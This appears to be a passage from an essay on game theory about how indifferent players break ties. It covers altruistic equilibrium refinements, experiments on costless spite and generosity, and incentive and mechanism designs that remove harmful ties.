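Karagözoğlu and colleagues give each player i a ranked list of the players i cares about, with i at the top. The list may leave some players out. Player i first finds all the strategies that maximise i's own payoff, then keeps the ones that are best for the second player on the list, then the ones among those that are best for the third, and so on. In a minimally altruistic Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy remains after all of these steps. If each player lists only themselves, this is ordinary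 Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where each player lists the other, it is the same as strong friendliness equilibrium.

The paper applies this to two people who each claim a share of a pie. If the claims add up to more than the whole pie, both get nothing. If they add up to less, each player gets their claim plus half of what is left. Neither benefits from having more than three quarters. Claims of 0.9 and 0.1 are an equilibrium, but the first player could claim 0.6 instead, receive 0.75 and leave the other with 0.25. In a worse equilibrium, both claim the whole pie and get nothing, although either could claim zero and let the other have it all. If each player lists the other, this rules out both equilibria and leaves only those in which the claims add up to exactly the whole pie and neither is above three quarters.

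The traffic example with three drivers and two routes has six pure equilibria, in each of which one driver has a route alone and arrives on time. Suppose driver 3 has an emergency. Drivers 1 and 2 each list driver 3 after themselves, and driver 3 lists nobody else. If driver 1 is alone on route A, drivers 2 and 3 are both late on route B. Driver 2 could switch to A and would still be late, but driver 3 would then arrive on time. This rules out the equilibrium, and the same reasoning rules out every other one in which driver 1 or 2 is alone. Only two remain, with driver 3 alone on A or on B.

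As before, exactly one driver arrives on time. But there is no longer any equilibrium in which driver 1 or driver 2 does, even though neither would give up anything for driver 3 when choosing a route.

### Why this equilibrium may not exist

In the inspection game's only Nash equilibrium, the firm violates the safety rule one time in ten and the inspector inspects half the time. Suppose the firm's list includes the inspector. A minimally altruistic equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium, so this is the only candidate. The firm expects 0 whether it complies or violates, so it must choose what is best for the inspector, which is to comply every time. But in this equilibrium it sometimes violates the rule, so the game has no minimally altruistic equilibrium.

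The usual existence proof fails here because friendly best responses don't have a closed graph. If the inspector inspects 49%, 49.9% or 49.99% of the time, the firm's only best response is to violate. At exactly 50%, the firm is indifferent between complying and violating, and the friendly choice is to comply. Violating is therefore the friendly best response at inspection rates just below 50%, however close, but not at 50% itself.

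Karagözoğlu and colleagues restore existence with standard assumptions about strategies and payoffs and a condition they call empathy. If player i favours player j, empathy requires that, whatever the others do, at least one of i's best responses is also what j would choose for i. The friendly choice is then at least as good for j as every strategy i has, and this weak inequality still holds in the limit. Without empathy, the friendly choice only has to be better for j than the strategies that tie with it for i, and new ties can appear in the limit.

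The empathy condition fails in the inspection game. If the inspector inspects 40% of the time, the firm does best by violating, but the inspector would have it comply. The paper acknowledges that empathy is very restrictive, since it rules out any conflict between what a player wants to do and what the favoured person wants them to do. But an equilibrium can be minimally altruistic without empathy. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a strict equilibrium, so it is minimally altruistic whatever the lists are, even though each player would want the other to cooperate.

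The inspection game does have a slightly altruistic equilibrium. When ε is 0.01, the inspector inspects about 49.5% of the time and the firm violates about 10.1% of the time, and these probabilities approach the original ones as ε shrinks. A small change in the inspection rate can offset the firm's small concern for the inspector. No such change can offset a tie-breaking rule, because the rule applies only when the firm is exactly indifferent, and then it settles the choice completely. The refinement guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but in this game it does so by keeping one in which the firm fails to help the inspector even though helping would not lower its own payoff.

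That equilibrium even satisfies the Friendliness Property, which covers only switches that lead to another equilibrium. If the firm switched to complying every time, the inspector would stop inspecting, so the result would not be an equilibrium.

### Berge equilibrium

Berge equilibrium asks for much more altruism. As Colman, Körner and colleagues (2011), in *Mutual support in games*, define it, a combination s is a Berge equilibrium if, for every player i,

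u_i(s_i, s_-i) ≥ u_i(s_i, t_-i) for every combination t_-i that the others could use.

In a Berge equilibrium, all the others do the best they can for each player given that player's own strategy, whereas in a Nash equilibrium each player does the best they can for themselves given the others' strategies. The only Berge equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual cooperation, because cooperating always raises the other player's payoff by 2. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because each player could gain 1 by defecting.

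Such generosity can also leave everyone worse off. If we swap the two payoffs in every cell of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who helps loses 2 and the other player gains only 1. Both players then get 2 in the Nash equilibrium but only 1 in the Berge equilibrium.

Colman and colleagues show that some games have no Berge equilibrium in pure strategies. In a simple example from Karagözoğlu and colleagues, player 1 alone chooses between payoffs of (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Player 2 prefers the first and player 3 the second, so neither choice is best for both. With a priority list, player 1 favours whichever of them ranks higher, so the game always has a minimally altruistic equilibrium. In any game, a combination of strategies that is both a Nash and a Berge equilibrium is also minimally altruistic, whatever the players' priority lists.

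### Whom do the players favour?

In the same game, anyone who can choose player 1's list can choose the prediction. If player 1 ranks player 2 above player 3, the only minimally altruistic equilibrium is (2, 1, 0). If player 1 ranks player 3 above player 2, it is (2, 0, 1).

Slightly altruistic equilibrium gives everyone equal weight instead of using a priority list. This requires adding up different players' payoffs, so the result can depend on the units used to measure them. Priority lists avoid this problem because they don't require weighing one player's gain against another's loss.

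De Marco and Morgan also consider unequal weights. An equilibrium still exists for any fixed set of weights, but someone has to choose them. We might instead accept only equilibria that survive every set of small weights. In one of the paper's examples, player 1 in effect chooses between the payoffs (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1). Player 1 picks the first if player 3 has slightly more weight and the second if player 2 does, so no equilibrium survives every set of weights.

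Karagözoğlu and colleagues reply that Nash equilibrium is just as sensitive to payoffs. That is true, but a game's description already includes its payoffs. To use their refinement, we also need to know whom each player would favour in a tie, which we cannot work out from the payoffs.

### When goodwill backfires

A player can lose by moving up someone else's list. Karagözoğlu and colleagues give this example, in which player 3 has only one strategy:

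| | x₂ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1, 3, 0 | 1, 4, 0 |
| y₁ | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 0, 1 |
| z₁ | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |

Player 2 cares only about their own payoff. If player 1 ranks player 3 above player 2, the only minimally altruistic equilibrium in pure strategies is (y₁, x₂), which gives player 2 a payoff of 2.

Suppose player 1 ranks player 2 above player 3. Against x₂, player 1 switches from y₁ to x₁, which raises player 2's payoff to 3. But player 2 can then get 4 by switching to y₂. Against y₂, player 1 does better with y₁ or z₁ than with x₁, and chooses z₁ because it is better for player 2. Neither wants to switch from (z₁, y₂), and this is the only equilibrium. Player 2 gets 1, while player 1's payoff has risen from 1 to 2.

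Goodwill can also hurt the person who has it. In a similar two-player game from the same paper, we can choose the payoffs so that the game has two pure equilibria when player 1 is selfish, worth (5, 1) and (2, 1). If player 1 starts to favour player 2, only (2, 1) remains. Player 1 loses the chance of getting 5, and player 2 gains nothing.

The authors again compare this with ordinary payoffs, since raising a player's payoffs in some cells can also lower what that player gets in equilibrium. The comparison is a good one because in both cases the change affects what others expect, and their responses can outweigh the direct benefit. A refinement can therefore require every player to break ties in the others' favour and still select an outcome that is worse for the player they meant to help.

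### When goodwill is missing

Favourable tie-breaking also does not protect the others from a player who feels no goodwill towards them. Ohnishi's *Non-Altruistic Equilibria* (2018) argues that an indifferent player facing a rival may well choose the option that leaves the rival with less. Ohnishi's rule, under which indifferent players minimise the total of the others' payoffs, is the same condition as sum-secure equilibrium.

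A version of one of Ohnishi's examples shows why a player might want to be known for breaking ties against the others. Player 1 moves first and has two options. The first gives player 2 a payoff of 0 and lets player 2 decide whether player 1 gets 10 or 0. The second gives player 1 a payoff of 9 and player 2 a payoff of 10. Player 1 takes the first option if player 2 is expected to break ties in player 1's favour, and the second if player 2 is expected to break them against player 1. Breaking ties in player 1's favour therefore lowers player 2's payoff by 10 and raises player 1's by only 1.

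People who rely on someone else's goodwill can lose too. In the concert example, following the advice of a forecaster on a flat fee is worth 3 to the organiser if the forecaster is friendly and −5 if the forecaster is hostile. If the chance of hostility is k, following the advice is worth

3(1 − k) − 5k = 3 − 8k.

This is better than cancelling the concert as long as k is below 3/8. A friendly refinement in effect sets k to zero. Secure equilibrium guards against the worst case, so under it the organiser always cancels. Requiring both refinements does not generally solve the problem. A two-player equilibrium is both secure and strongly friendly only if all of each player's best responses give the other player the same payoff, so the ties were harmless to begin with.

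## What people do when the choice costs them nothing

Friendly and hostile tie-breaking rules predict opposite choices from the same payoffs, which give no reason to prefer either rule. Economists have studied what people do in experiments where a participant decides how much money someone else gets, while the participant's own pay stays the same.

In these experiments the chooser earns the same amount whichever option they pick, but someone who enjoys cutting a stranger's pay isn't indifferent between the options. The results are therefore evidence about ties in money, the kind that arise in models of auctions and contracts where payoffs are sums of money.

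### Setting one other person's pay

For *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), Charness and Rabin ran small games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. In one game, 26 people in Berkeley would each get $4 whatever they did, and had to decide whether an anonymous partner got $7.50 or $4. Eight of them (31%) chose $4. The researchers paid each participant for two of eight outcomes, picked at random.

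With so few people, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 17% to 50%. But Charness and Rabin also report an experiment by Charness and Grosskopf in which participants got 600 pesetas whatever they chose. 33% gave the other person 600 rather than 900, but only 11% gave 400 rather than 600. When 108 participants, again with a fixed 600 pesetas, could give the other person any amount between 300 and 1,200, 74% chose 1,200 and 8% chose less than 600.

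The generosity game offers a similar range of choices. A proposer gets a fixed amount and chooses the size of the total, and one other person gets the rest. Güth, Levati and Ploner (2009), in *Making the World a Better Place*, studied the game with 384 students in Jena, and the proposer always got €6. In one version, 32 proposers could give the other person any whole number of euros from 1 to 11. Fifteen gave €11, ten gave €6, and five gave less than €6, including two who gave €1. More than half held back money they could have given at no cost to themselves, but most of them chose an equal split.

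In another version, the most a proposer could give was €5, so the other person would always end up behind. Of 32 proposers, 21 gave the full €5 and none gave the minimum of €1. Güth and colleagues repeated this version with a veto, which let the other person reject the offer and leave both with nothing. The veto gave proposers a financial reason to be generous. Half of the responders said they would reject €1, and 31 of the 32 proposers offered €5.

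### When two other people are affected

Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, tested ties in which the choice affects two other people. They asked economics students in Berlin to choose among three ways of paying a group of three. Each student chose as if they were person 2. The researchers then assigned the roles and counted only the choice of the student who became person 2. The table shows five of the games in which person 2's pay was fixed. Payments are in German marks, worth about 50 US cents each, with person 2's in the middle.

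| Person 2's position | Option A | Option B | Option C | Number choosing A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, and A is best for both others | 16, 8, 5 | 13, 8, 3 | 10, 8, 1 | 21, 8, 1 |
| Middle, and A is best for the poorest and in total | 8.2, 5.6, 4.6 | 8.8, 5.6, 3.6 | 9.4, 5.6, 2.6 | 57, 7, 4 |
| Middle, and A has the highest total but is worst for the poorest | 9.4, 6.4, 2.6 | 8.4, 6.4, 3.2 | 7.4, 6.4, 3.8 | 27, 16, 25 |
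| Richest | 11, 12, 2 | 8, 12, 3 | 5, 12, 4 | 8, 6, 16 |
| Poorest | 14, 4, 5 | 11, 4, 6 | 8, 4, 7 | 18, 2, 10 |

In the first game, 70% of the students chose the option that was best for both of the other people. The remaining 30% gave both of them less and gained nothing. In all the later games, the option that was best for one of these two people was worst for the other. In the second game, the option that was best for the poorest person also had the highest total, and nearly everyone chose it. When no option did both, some students chose the one that was best for the poorest person and others chose the one with the highest total.

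Two of Charness and Rabin's games show how this conflict depends on the amounts. The researchers fixed the chooser's pay and kept it secret until the end so that participants couldn't compare it with the others' pay. In one game, 54% of 24 choosers chose to give the other two people 750 and 375 instead of 400 each. In the other, only 18% of 22 choosers chose to give them 1,200 and 0 instead of 400 each, although this raised the total by more. A rule that gives the two people's money equal weight, as slightly altruistic equilibrium would here, predicts the higher total in both games and is wrong about most choosers in the second.

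Equality can also outweigh generosity when nobody is poor. Güth, Pull and colleagues (*Equity versus Efficiency*, 2010) ran a three-person generosity game with students in economics courses in Tübingen. In some versions, the proposer and a second person each got 6 whatever the proposer chose, and the proposer could give the third person anything from 0 to 10. Almost none of the 45 proposers gave 10. The usual choice was 6, which made all three equal and cost the third person 4 without helping anyone. When the two fixed amounts were 9 and 3, which made equality impossible, proposers more often chose the largest total.

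Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, questioned whether the Berlin results apply to other people. They found that students of economics and business cared more about the total than other students did, and suggested that they had learned to value efficiency in their first semester. This may explain some of the choices in Berlin, but it can't fully explain generosity in such games, because only about 8% of the participants in Jena studied economics or business, and the largest group there still gave the maximum. The students in Tübingen were taking economics courses, yet often chose equality.

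Engelmann and Strobel also checked whether uncertainty about roles had made people kinder, because a student might have imagined ending up as person 1 or 3. When students knew their roles in advance, the number choosing the highest total fell by a sixth in the two games tested, which could be due to chance.

Karagözoğlu and colleagues cite some of these experiments as at least partial support for the assumption that players break ties in others' favour. But many participants also gave up money to benefit others. In a variant of the first Berlin game, person 2 got 7 marks from option A and 9 from option C. Although option A now cost them 2 marks, 23 of 30 students still chose it. These people care how much money the others get, so a model should include that concern in their payoffs rather than treat it as a rule for breaking ties.

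### Raising the price a rival pays

In an ordinary second-price auction, a bidder who tries to raise a rival's price may win by accident. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) removed this risk in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*.

In each auction, three students submitted first bids. They then learned the highest first bid and submitted final bids, which could not be lower than their first ones. The highest final bid won, and the winner paid the second-highest. Anyone who lost could buy an identical item afterwards at a fixed price, so a student often had no reason to try to win. If a student first bid 60 and the highest first bid was 100, the student could repeat the bid of 60 or go as high as 99 without any risk of winning. A higher losing bid could raise the price the winner paid, but no other participant received the extra money.

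Forty-eight students in Maastricht each took part in 16 auctions. They were paid for two of these, chosen at random, and their total earnings averaged about €15. In 383 of the 768 final bids, the student stayed below the highest first bid and so was not trying to win. Live Science's *The Science of Spite Explained* appears to report that 68% of these bids were higher than the student's own first bid, and that 31% were as high as they could be without winning. The article doesn't make clear which bids the percentages refer to, but this reading roughly fits the paper's finding that nearly 70% of the bids were at one extreme or the other.

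Of the 45 students who had a chance to raise a rival's price safely, five always raised their bids as far as possible and six never raised them. Neither the amount at stake nor the student's gender made a measurable difference. Students bid more spitefully as the experiment went on.

Kimbrough and Reiss classified 73% of the students as consistent because these students' level of spite showed no significant trend over time. But a student who switched back and forth at random would also show no trend, so the students who always or never raised their bids are stronger evidence of a stable personality.

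The design may also have encouraged higher bids. Every student had to enter a final bid, which could not be lower than their earlier one. Some may have raised their bids because they thought the experimenters expected them to do something.

### Destroying other people's money

*The pleasure of being nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2009) reports an experiment in which two players each received some money and repeatedly decided, at the same time, how much of the other's to destroy. In one treatment, some money also disappeared at random, so a player could pass off deliberate destruction as bad luck. In this treatment, players destroyed money in almost 40% of their decisions. Destruction was rare when everyone could see who had done what.

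The published summary of this game mentions no charge for destroying money. *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009) studies a game that does charge the destroyer, so destroying money there is costly spite rather than a choice between options that pay the destroyer the same. Players start with equal amounts and play once. They destroyed money significantly more often when there was some chance that the other player's money would disappear anyway.

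Since the two designs differ in this way, an average across money-burning experiments doesn't measure how often people break ties harmfully. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* presents two meta-analyses of such research and describes the literature as smaller and more varied than the one on generosity.

### Why the results differ

Envy explains some of the harm. In Charness and Grosskopf's experiment, the share of people who cut the other person's pay fell from 33% to 11% when that person would not have been ahead of them. But envy can't explain why a proposer in Jena gave €1 and kept €6. It also doesn't fit the auctions well. A student who expects to pay more for the item afterwards has more reason to envy the winner, but Kimbrough and Reiss found no link between that price and spite. Abbink and Sadrieh point out that destruction in their game did not reduce inequality (quoted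 in Improbable Research's *The pleasure of being nasty*, 2016).

How the other person has behaved matters too. In several of Charness and Rabin's games, player A could either take a fixed outcome or let player B choose between two others that paid B the same amount as each other. B chose before learning what A had done, knowing that the choice would count only if A had passed up the fixed outcome. The table lists A's pay first, in units worth $1 per 100 in Berkeley and about 70 cents per 100 in Barcelona.

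| What A gave up | B's options | Number of B players | Share choosing less for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since A had no choice | 750, 400 or 400, 400 | 26 | 31% |
| 750, 0 | 750, 400 or 400, 400 | 36 | 6% |
| 550, 550 | 750, 400 or 400, 400 | 36 | 33% |
| 100, 1,000 | 125, 125 or 75, 125 | 32 | 34% |
| 450, 900 | 400, 400 or 200, 400 | 26 | 35% |

Almost no B players harmed A after A had generously given up an outcome that would have left B with nothing. In the last two rows, A's move took a lot of money from B, and about a third of B players punished A at no cost to themselves, although this left A poorer than B. In Charness and Grosskopf's experiment, where A had done nothing wrong, only 11% made a comparable cut to A's payoff. In the third row, A also made B worse off in the hope of getting more, but B players harmed A hardly more often than when A had no choice, which surprised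 Charness and Rabin.

A three-person game gives stronger evidence of retaliation. Player A could either give everyone 800 or let C choose between payments of (100, 1,200, 400) and (1,200, 200, 400) to A, B and C. C received 400 either way, and the second option had a higher total and gave more to the poorest player. Even so, 12 of 15 C players chose the first, which left A with 100.

Retaliation is a poor explanation for the auction results, because students couldn't tell whether another bidder had raised their price on purpose. Some told the researchers afterwards that they wanted to teach high bidders a lesson. Kimbrough told Live Science that this made little sense, because everyone had already submitted all their first bids.

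People also seem more willing to do harm when they can hide it. Abbink and Sadrieh's comparison doesn't establish this by itself, because players who could see who had destroyed their money could take revenge in later rounds, so open destruction risked a loss. Abbink and Herrmann's game lasted only one round, which ruled out revenge, and destruction still rose when players could blame it on bad luck. The auctions also let people hide harm, since the winner couldn't tell a spiteful bid from an ordinary one.

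People's choices also depend on which options are available. When proposers in Jena could give up to €11, 29 of 32 gave at least €5. When the maximum was €5, only 21 of 32 gave it. A rule that ranks outcomes only by what each person gets would not predict this difference, because anyone willing to give €5 or more in the first case should give €5 in the second.

Some apparent harm probably comes from confusion or carelessness, which costs a player nothing when their own pay is fixed. Engelmann and Strobel note that random error could account for the 30% who didn't choose the best option for both others. In Tübingen, 128 of the 460 students failed the questions that checked whether they understood the game, and Güth and colleagues excluded them from the analysis. Güth, Levati and Ploner couldn't rule out random choice in the version where the other person always got more than the proposer.

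Confusion is less likely to explain the bids in the auctions. The increases clustered at zero and at the maximum, whereas they would have been evenly spread if students had picked at random among the bids that couldn't win. Students might also have looked spiteful if they had bid what the item was worth to them or the later fixed price, but the bids didn't follow either amount.

The remaining explanation is rivalry. Someone who has just lost an auction may see the winner as an opponent, while someone asked to divide money in an experiment may think about fairness. This could explain why raising a rival's price was more common than cutting a stranger's pay, but none of these experiments tests it directly. Researchers would have to offer all participants the same payments and secrecy, and describe the choice as a competition to only half of them.

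### Which tie-breaking assumption to use

For a single, visible choice about one stranger's pay, friendly tie-breaking is the better prediction, but it can still fail often enough to matter. In the earlier concert example, following the advice of a forecaster on a flat fee is worth 3 − 8k to the organiser, where k is the chance that the forecaster is hostile. If k were 31%, the share who cut their partner's pay in Berkeley, the advice would be worth about 0.5. If k were 40%, close to the rate of hidden destruction, it would be worth −0.2 and the organiser should cancel. We don't know how often real forecasters would lie in this position, but the advice might not be worth following even if most of them were honest.

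When an indifferent player's choice helps one bystander and hurts another, a model should allow for the player caring about the poorer bystander as well as the total payoff. If players know how others have treated them, the model should also let this affect how they break ties. In an auction where bidders can safely and secretly raise a rival's price, the evidence favours assuming that indifferent bidders will do so, although about a third of the bids in Maastricht did no harm.

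A small cost can reduce harm considerably. In Charness and Grosskopf's experiment, when participants chose between 625 pesetas each and 600 for themselves with 1,200 for the other person, about a third chose 625 each, harming the other person to gain 25 pesetas, or about 17 cents. When the options were 600 each and 625 for themselves with 1,200 for the other, so that harming the other person cost them 25 pesetas, only 12% did so.

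## Payments and rules that remove harmful ties

In the concert example, the forecaster loses nothing by misleading the organiser because the fee is the same for a true report and a false one. A refinement leaves the fee unchanged and adds an assumption about how the forecaster breaks the tie. The organiser could instead change the fee so that the two reports no longer tie.

### Why the cheapest contract leaves a tie

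Suppose an employer has a project worth 20 if it succeeds. It is certain to succeed if a worker makes an effort, which costs the worker 1, and it succeeds half the time if the worker shirks. The employer can't see the effort but can pay a bonus b when the project succeeds. The worker gets b − 1 from working and expects b/2 from shirking, so working is a best response if

b − 1 ≥ b/2,

which means that b must be at least 2. When the worker makes the effort, the employer keeps 20 − b, so the best contract pays exactly 2.

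With that bonus, the worker gets 1 either way. If the worker shirks, the employer's expected payoff falls from 18 to 9. Economists usually assume that the worker breaks the tie in the employer's favour, partly because there might otherwise be no best contract. A bonus of 2.01 is worse for the employer than 2.001, which is worse than 2.0001, but a bonus of exactly 2 would bring in only 9 if the worker shirked.

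The employer saves almost nothing by relying on the tie. Raising the bonus to 2.01 costs 0.01 and gives the worker a strict reason to work, but a weak one, because the worker would lose only 0.005 by shirking. To raise that loss to 0.5, the employer has to pay a bonus of 3. The bonus needed therefore depends on how large a loss the worker would bother to avoid.

A small payment can also fix the caretaker's flat-fee contract, under which the employer loses 300 if the caretaker picks the worse of two equally tiring methods. A bonus of 1 for the better method would remove the tie. But as with a scoring rule, the employer has to be able to check what it is paying for, in this case the caretaker's method.

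### Accepting an offer of nothing

A contract also has to be good enough for the other side to accept, as in the Ultimatum game. If player 1 must demand a whole-number percentage, the game has two subgame perfect equilibria in pure strategies, with payoffs of (100, 0) and (99, 1). If player 1 can demand any fraction, only (100, 0) remains.

Player 2 must accept every demand below 100, because accepting leaves player 2 with something. If player 2 rejected a demand of 100 with positive probability, player 1 would do better with a demand slightly below 100. But for any demand below 100, the demand halfway between it and 100 would be better still, so player 1 would have no best demand and there would be no equilibrium. In equilibrium, player 2 therefore accepts 100 for certain.

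This argument gives player 2 no reason to accept, since refusing would cost nothing. If player 1 demands 99.99 instead, player 2 strictly prefers to accept, and player 1 gives up only 0.01. Real responders may want more than that. In the Jena experiment with a veto, half of the responders said they would reject €1. Someone who would rather have nothing than accept an insulting offer isn't indifferent between accepting and refusing it, so player 1 has to offer enough to outweigh the insult.

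### Strong and weak Stackelberg equilibrium

In both examples, one player (the leader) commits to something, and the other (the follower) sees it before responding. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The follower breaks ties in the leader's favour in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium and against the leader in a weak one. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) describes the strong version as the dominant one in algorithmic game theory. Researchers have used it to plan airport security, where a defender commits to a random patrol schedule and an attacker may watch before choosing a target.

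Suppose the inspector in the earlier inspection game announces a probability of inspection, r, and sticks to it. The firm expects 5 − 10r from violating the safety rule and 0 from complying, so it is indifferent when r is 1/2. As before, the inspector then expects −0.5 if the firm complies and −5.5 if it violates.

If the inspector raises r to 0.51, the firm strictly prefers to comply, and the inspector expects −0.51. The inspector can get as close to −0.5 as it likes without relying on the firm's goodwill. However, there is no weak Stackelberg equilibrium, because the inspector's payoff keeps rising as r falls towards 1/2 and then drops to −5.5 at 1/2. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) similarly proves that, in the games it studies, an equilibrium always exists if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour but may not exist if the follower breaks them against the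 leader.

von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, showed that the inspector's situation is typical. In a finite two-player game where the leader can randomise, the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, and in almost all games the interval is a single number. The leader can then get arbitrarily close to the strong Stackelberg payoff however the follower breaks ties. The later version of their work, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010), also covers the exceptional games. Its main result is that the leader's payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as those from Nash equilibria of the game without commitment. The inspector, for example, gets only −1 when both sides choose at the same time.

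A small change closes the gap if it makes the reply the leader wants the follower's only best reply. This is impossible when the follower's options tie whatever the leader does, as they do for a forecaster whose fee is fixed. It can also be impossible when the follower's payoffs do depend on the leader, as in this game, where the leader chooses a row and the leader's payoff comes first:

| | L | M | R |
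|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 2 | 10, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 10, 1 | 0, 2 |

If the leader commits to each row with probability 1/2, the follower expects 1 from every column. The leader gets 10 if the follower picks M and 0 otherwise. With any other probabilities, either L or R gives the follower more than 1, so the follower never picks M, and the leader cannot break the tie in its own favor by changing the probabilities slightly. The leader's payoff is 10 under strong Stackelberg equilibrium and 0 under the weak version.

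*Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* gives a related example in which the leader's best outcome requires the follower to mix two actions equally. Whenever the follower has a unique best reply, it is one of the two pure actions, so the leader can't induce anything close to the equal mixture.

The tie in the table depends on the exact payoffs. If the leader could add 0.01 to the follower's payoff from M, M would be the only best reply to an equal mix of the rows. But Bulinski and colleagues note that in security games with limits on the possible patrols, the defender may be unable to make the small change that would break a tie.

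Their own result is about the commitment itself, not the payoff it can approach. If we draw both players' payoffs at random, the leader almost certainly has a unique best commitment. The follower can hurt the leader without lowering its own payoff if that commitment is a mixed strategy, but not if it is a pure strategy.

A leader who mixes usually prefers one of the mixed actions, given the follower's reply. If the follower strictly preferred that reply, the leader could gain by shifting a little probability towards the better action, because the reply would not change. The leader therefore keeps shifting until the follower is about to switch. The inspector, for example, inspects less and less often until the firm is indifferent.

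A commitment very close to the tie is still risky. When r is 0.51, a firm that violates the rule loses only 0.1, but the inspector loses 4.9. If firms might ignore losses of up to 1, the inspector should inspect slightly more than 60% of the time. This lowers the inspector's payoff from −0.51 to about −0.6 but removes the risk of a much larger loss.

### Winter's two workers

Making an equilibrium strict doesn't make it the only one. *Incentives and discrimination* (Winter, 2004) showed this for teams of workers. Suppose the employer's project now has two workers, and effort costs each of them 1. The project succeeds with probability 1 if both work, 1/2 if one works and 1/4 if neither does. The employer can pay each worker a bonus if the project succeeds.

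If each worker's bonus is 2, a worker whose colleague works gets 2 − 1 = 1 from working and ½ × 2 = 1 from shirking. It is an equilibrium for both to work, but either could shirk without lowering their own payoff. Doing so would reduce the colleague's expected payoff from 1 to 0 and the employer's from 16 to 8. Raising both bonuses to 2.01 removes the tie and costs the employer 0.02 in total.

But joint shirking is also an equilibrium. If one worker shirks, the other expects about 0.50 from shirking and only 0.005 from working. When both shirk, the project succeeds one time in four, and the employer's expected payoff is about 4. Both workers are worse off than if they both worked, but neither is indifferent, so a tie-breaking rule can't exclude this equilibrium.

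To exclude it, the employer has to pay at least one worker enough to work even if the other shirks. With a bonus of b, that worker expects b/2 − 1 from working and b/4 from shirking, so b has to be above 4. The second worker then knows that the first will work, so a bonus just above 2 is enough.

| Bonuses | Total if the project succeeds | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | Joint work, with ties, and joint shirking |
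| Just above 2 each | Just above 4 | Joint work, now strict, and joint shirking |
| Just above 4 and just above 2 | Just above 6 | Joint work only |
| Just above 4 each | Just above 8 | Joint work only |

(The table leaves out one equilibrium in mixed strategies, which exists only in the second row.)

Breaking the ties costs almost nothing, but making joint work the only equilibrium raises the wage bill by half and requires the employer to pay one of two identical workers about twice as much as the other. Achieving the same result with equal pay would double the original wage bill.

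Winter proved that the cheapest scheme of this kind pays every worker differently if and only if there are increasing returns to scale, meaning that a worker's effort adds more when more of the others work. In the example, the first worker's effort adds 1/4 to the probability of success and the second's adds 1/2. If the probabilities were 1, 3/4 and 1/4 instead, the smallest bonuses that make joint work a strict equilibrium would be just above 4 each, and they would also make it the only equilibrium. Winter also found that negligible differences between workers can lead to large differences in pay.

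### Non-bossy rules

An auctioneer or a government may have to set rules for many people whose preferences it doesn't know. Such a rule maps everyone's reported preferences to an outcome. It is strategy-proof if telling the truth is a best response whatever the others report. The second-price auction is strategy-proof, but a losing bidder can still raise the winner's price without lowering their own payoff.

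Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein (1981) proposed a condition called non-bossiness. If a person changes their report and their own share of the outcome stays the same, everyone else's share must stay the same too. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, use a slightly stronger version based on payoffs. If telling the truth and lying give a person the same payoff under their true preferences, both reports must lead to the same outcome.

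The two versions differ when a person is indifferent between different shares. Suppose a seller offers a painting to bidder 1 for 5 and gives it to bidder 2 for free if bidder 1 refuses. If the painting is worth exactly 5 to bidder 1, buying and refusing give bidder 1 the same payoff, but bidder 2's payoff depends on the choice. The original condition allows this because bidder 1's own share changes, but the stronger version does not.

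Under a strategy-proof rule that satisfies the stronger version of non-bossiness, any lie that changes the outcome lowers the liar's payoff, so the equilibrium in which everyone tells the truth is never exposed. Non-bossiness is similar to transference of decision-maker indifference, except that it compares lies only with the truth, while transference also compares lies with one another.

A non-bossy rule can still be a good one. Suppose three people choose a room temperature, and the rule picks the middle of the three temperatures they report. If their ideal temperatures are 18, 20 and 23 degrees, the result is 20. The person who wants 18 can change the result only by reporting more than 20, which makes the room even warmer. Saijo and colleagues note that this rule, the median voter rule, is strategy-proof, non-bossy and Pareto efficient, and has no dictator.

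The condition requires giving up much more in auctions. It excludes the second-price auction, and we saw earlier that a closely related requirement leaves only take-it-or-leave-it offers in a fixed order, which may not sell to the bidder who values the item most. A weaker condition, weak non-bossiness, allows a lie to affect others without changing the liar's payoff in some cases, as long as it would change that payoff in at least one other case. The second-price auction satisfies this condition, since any false bid would lower the bidder's payoff against some rival bids. But the condition doesn't protect the winner from a bidder who is sure to lose.

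### Secure implementation

Even under a non-bossy rule, people can lie in equilibrium. If all three people want a room cooler than 30 degrees but report 30, the median is 30. No one can change it alone, so no one gains by telling the truth.

Saijo and colleagues call a rule securely implementable if some mechanism gives everyone a dominant strategy that leads to the right outcome, and every Nash equilibrium of the mechanism leads to that outcome too. Here a dominant strategy is one that is a best response whatever the others do. (Secure equilibrium is a different idea, about players who can't hurt one another at no cost.)

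To find out when this is possible, suppose that a rule f is strategy-proof and that the reports ũ form a Nash equilibrium although the true preferences are u. Each person's report must be at least as good for them as the truth, because the reports form an equilibrium. The truth must also be at least as good as the report, because the rule is strategy-proof. The two therefore tie for every person, and so any bad equilibrium of a strategy-proof rule depends entirely on ties. To exclude all bad equilibria, we need to make sure that such ties never lead to the wrong outcome:

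if u_i(f(ũ)) = u_i(f(u_i, ũ_-i)) for every person i, then f(ũ) = f(u).

Saijo and colleagues call this the rectangular property. They prove that a rule is securely implementable if and only if it is strategy-proof and has this property. Such a rule also works when participants have private information, whatever they believe about one another.

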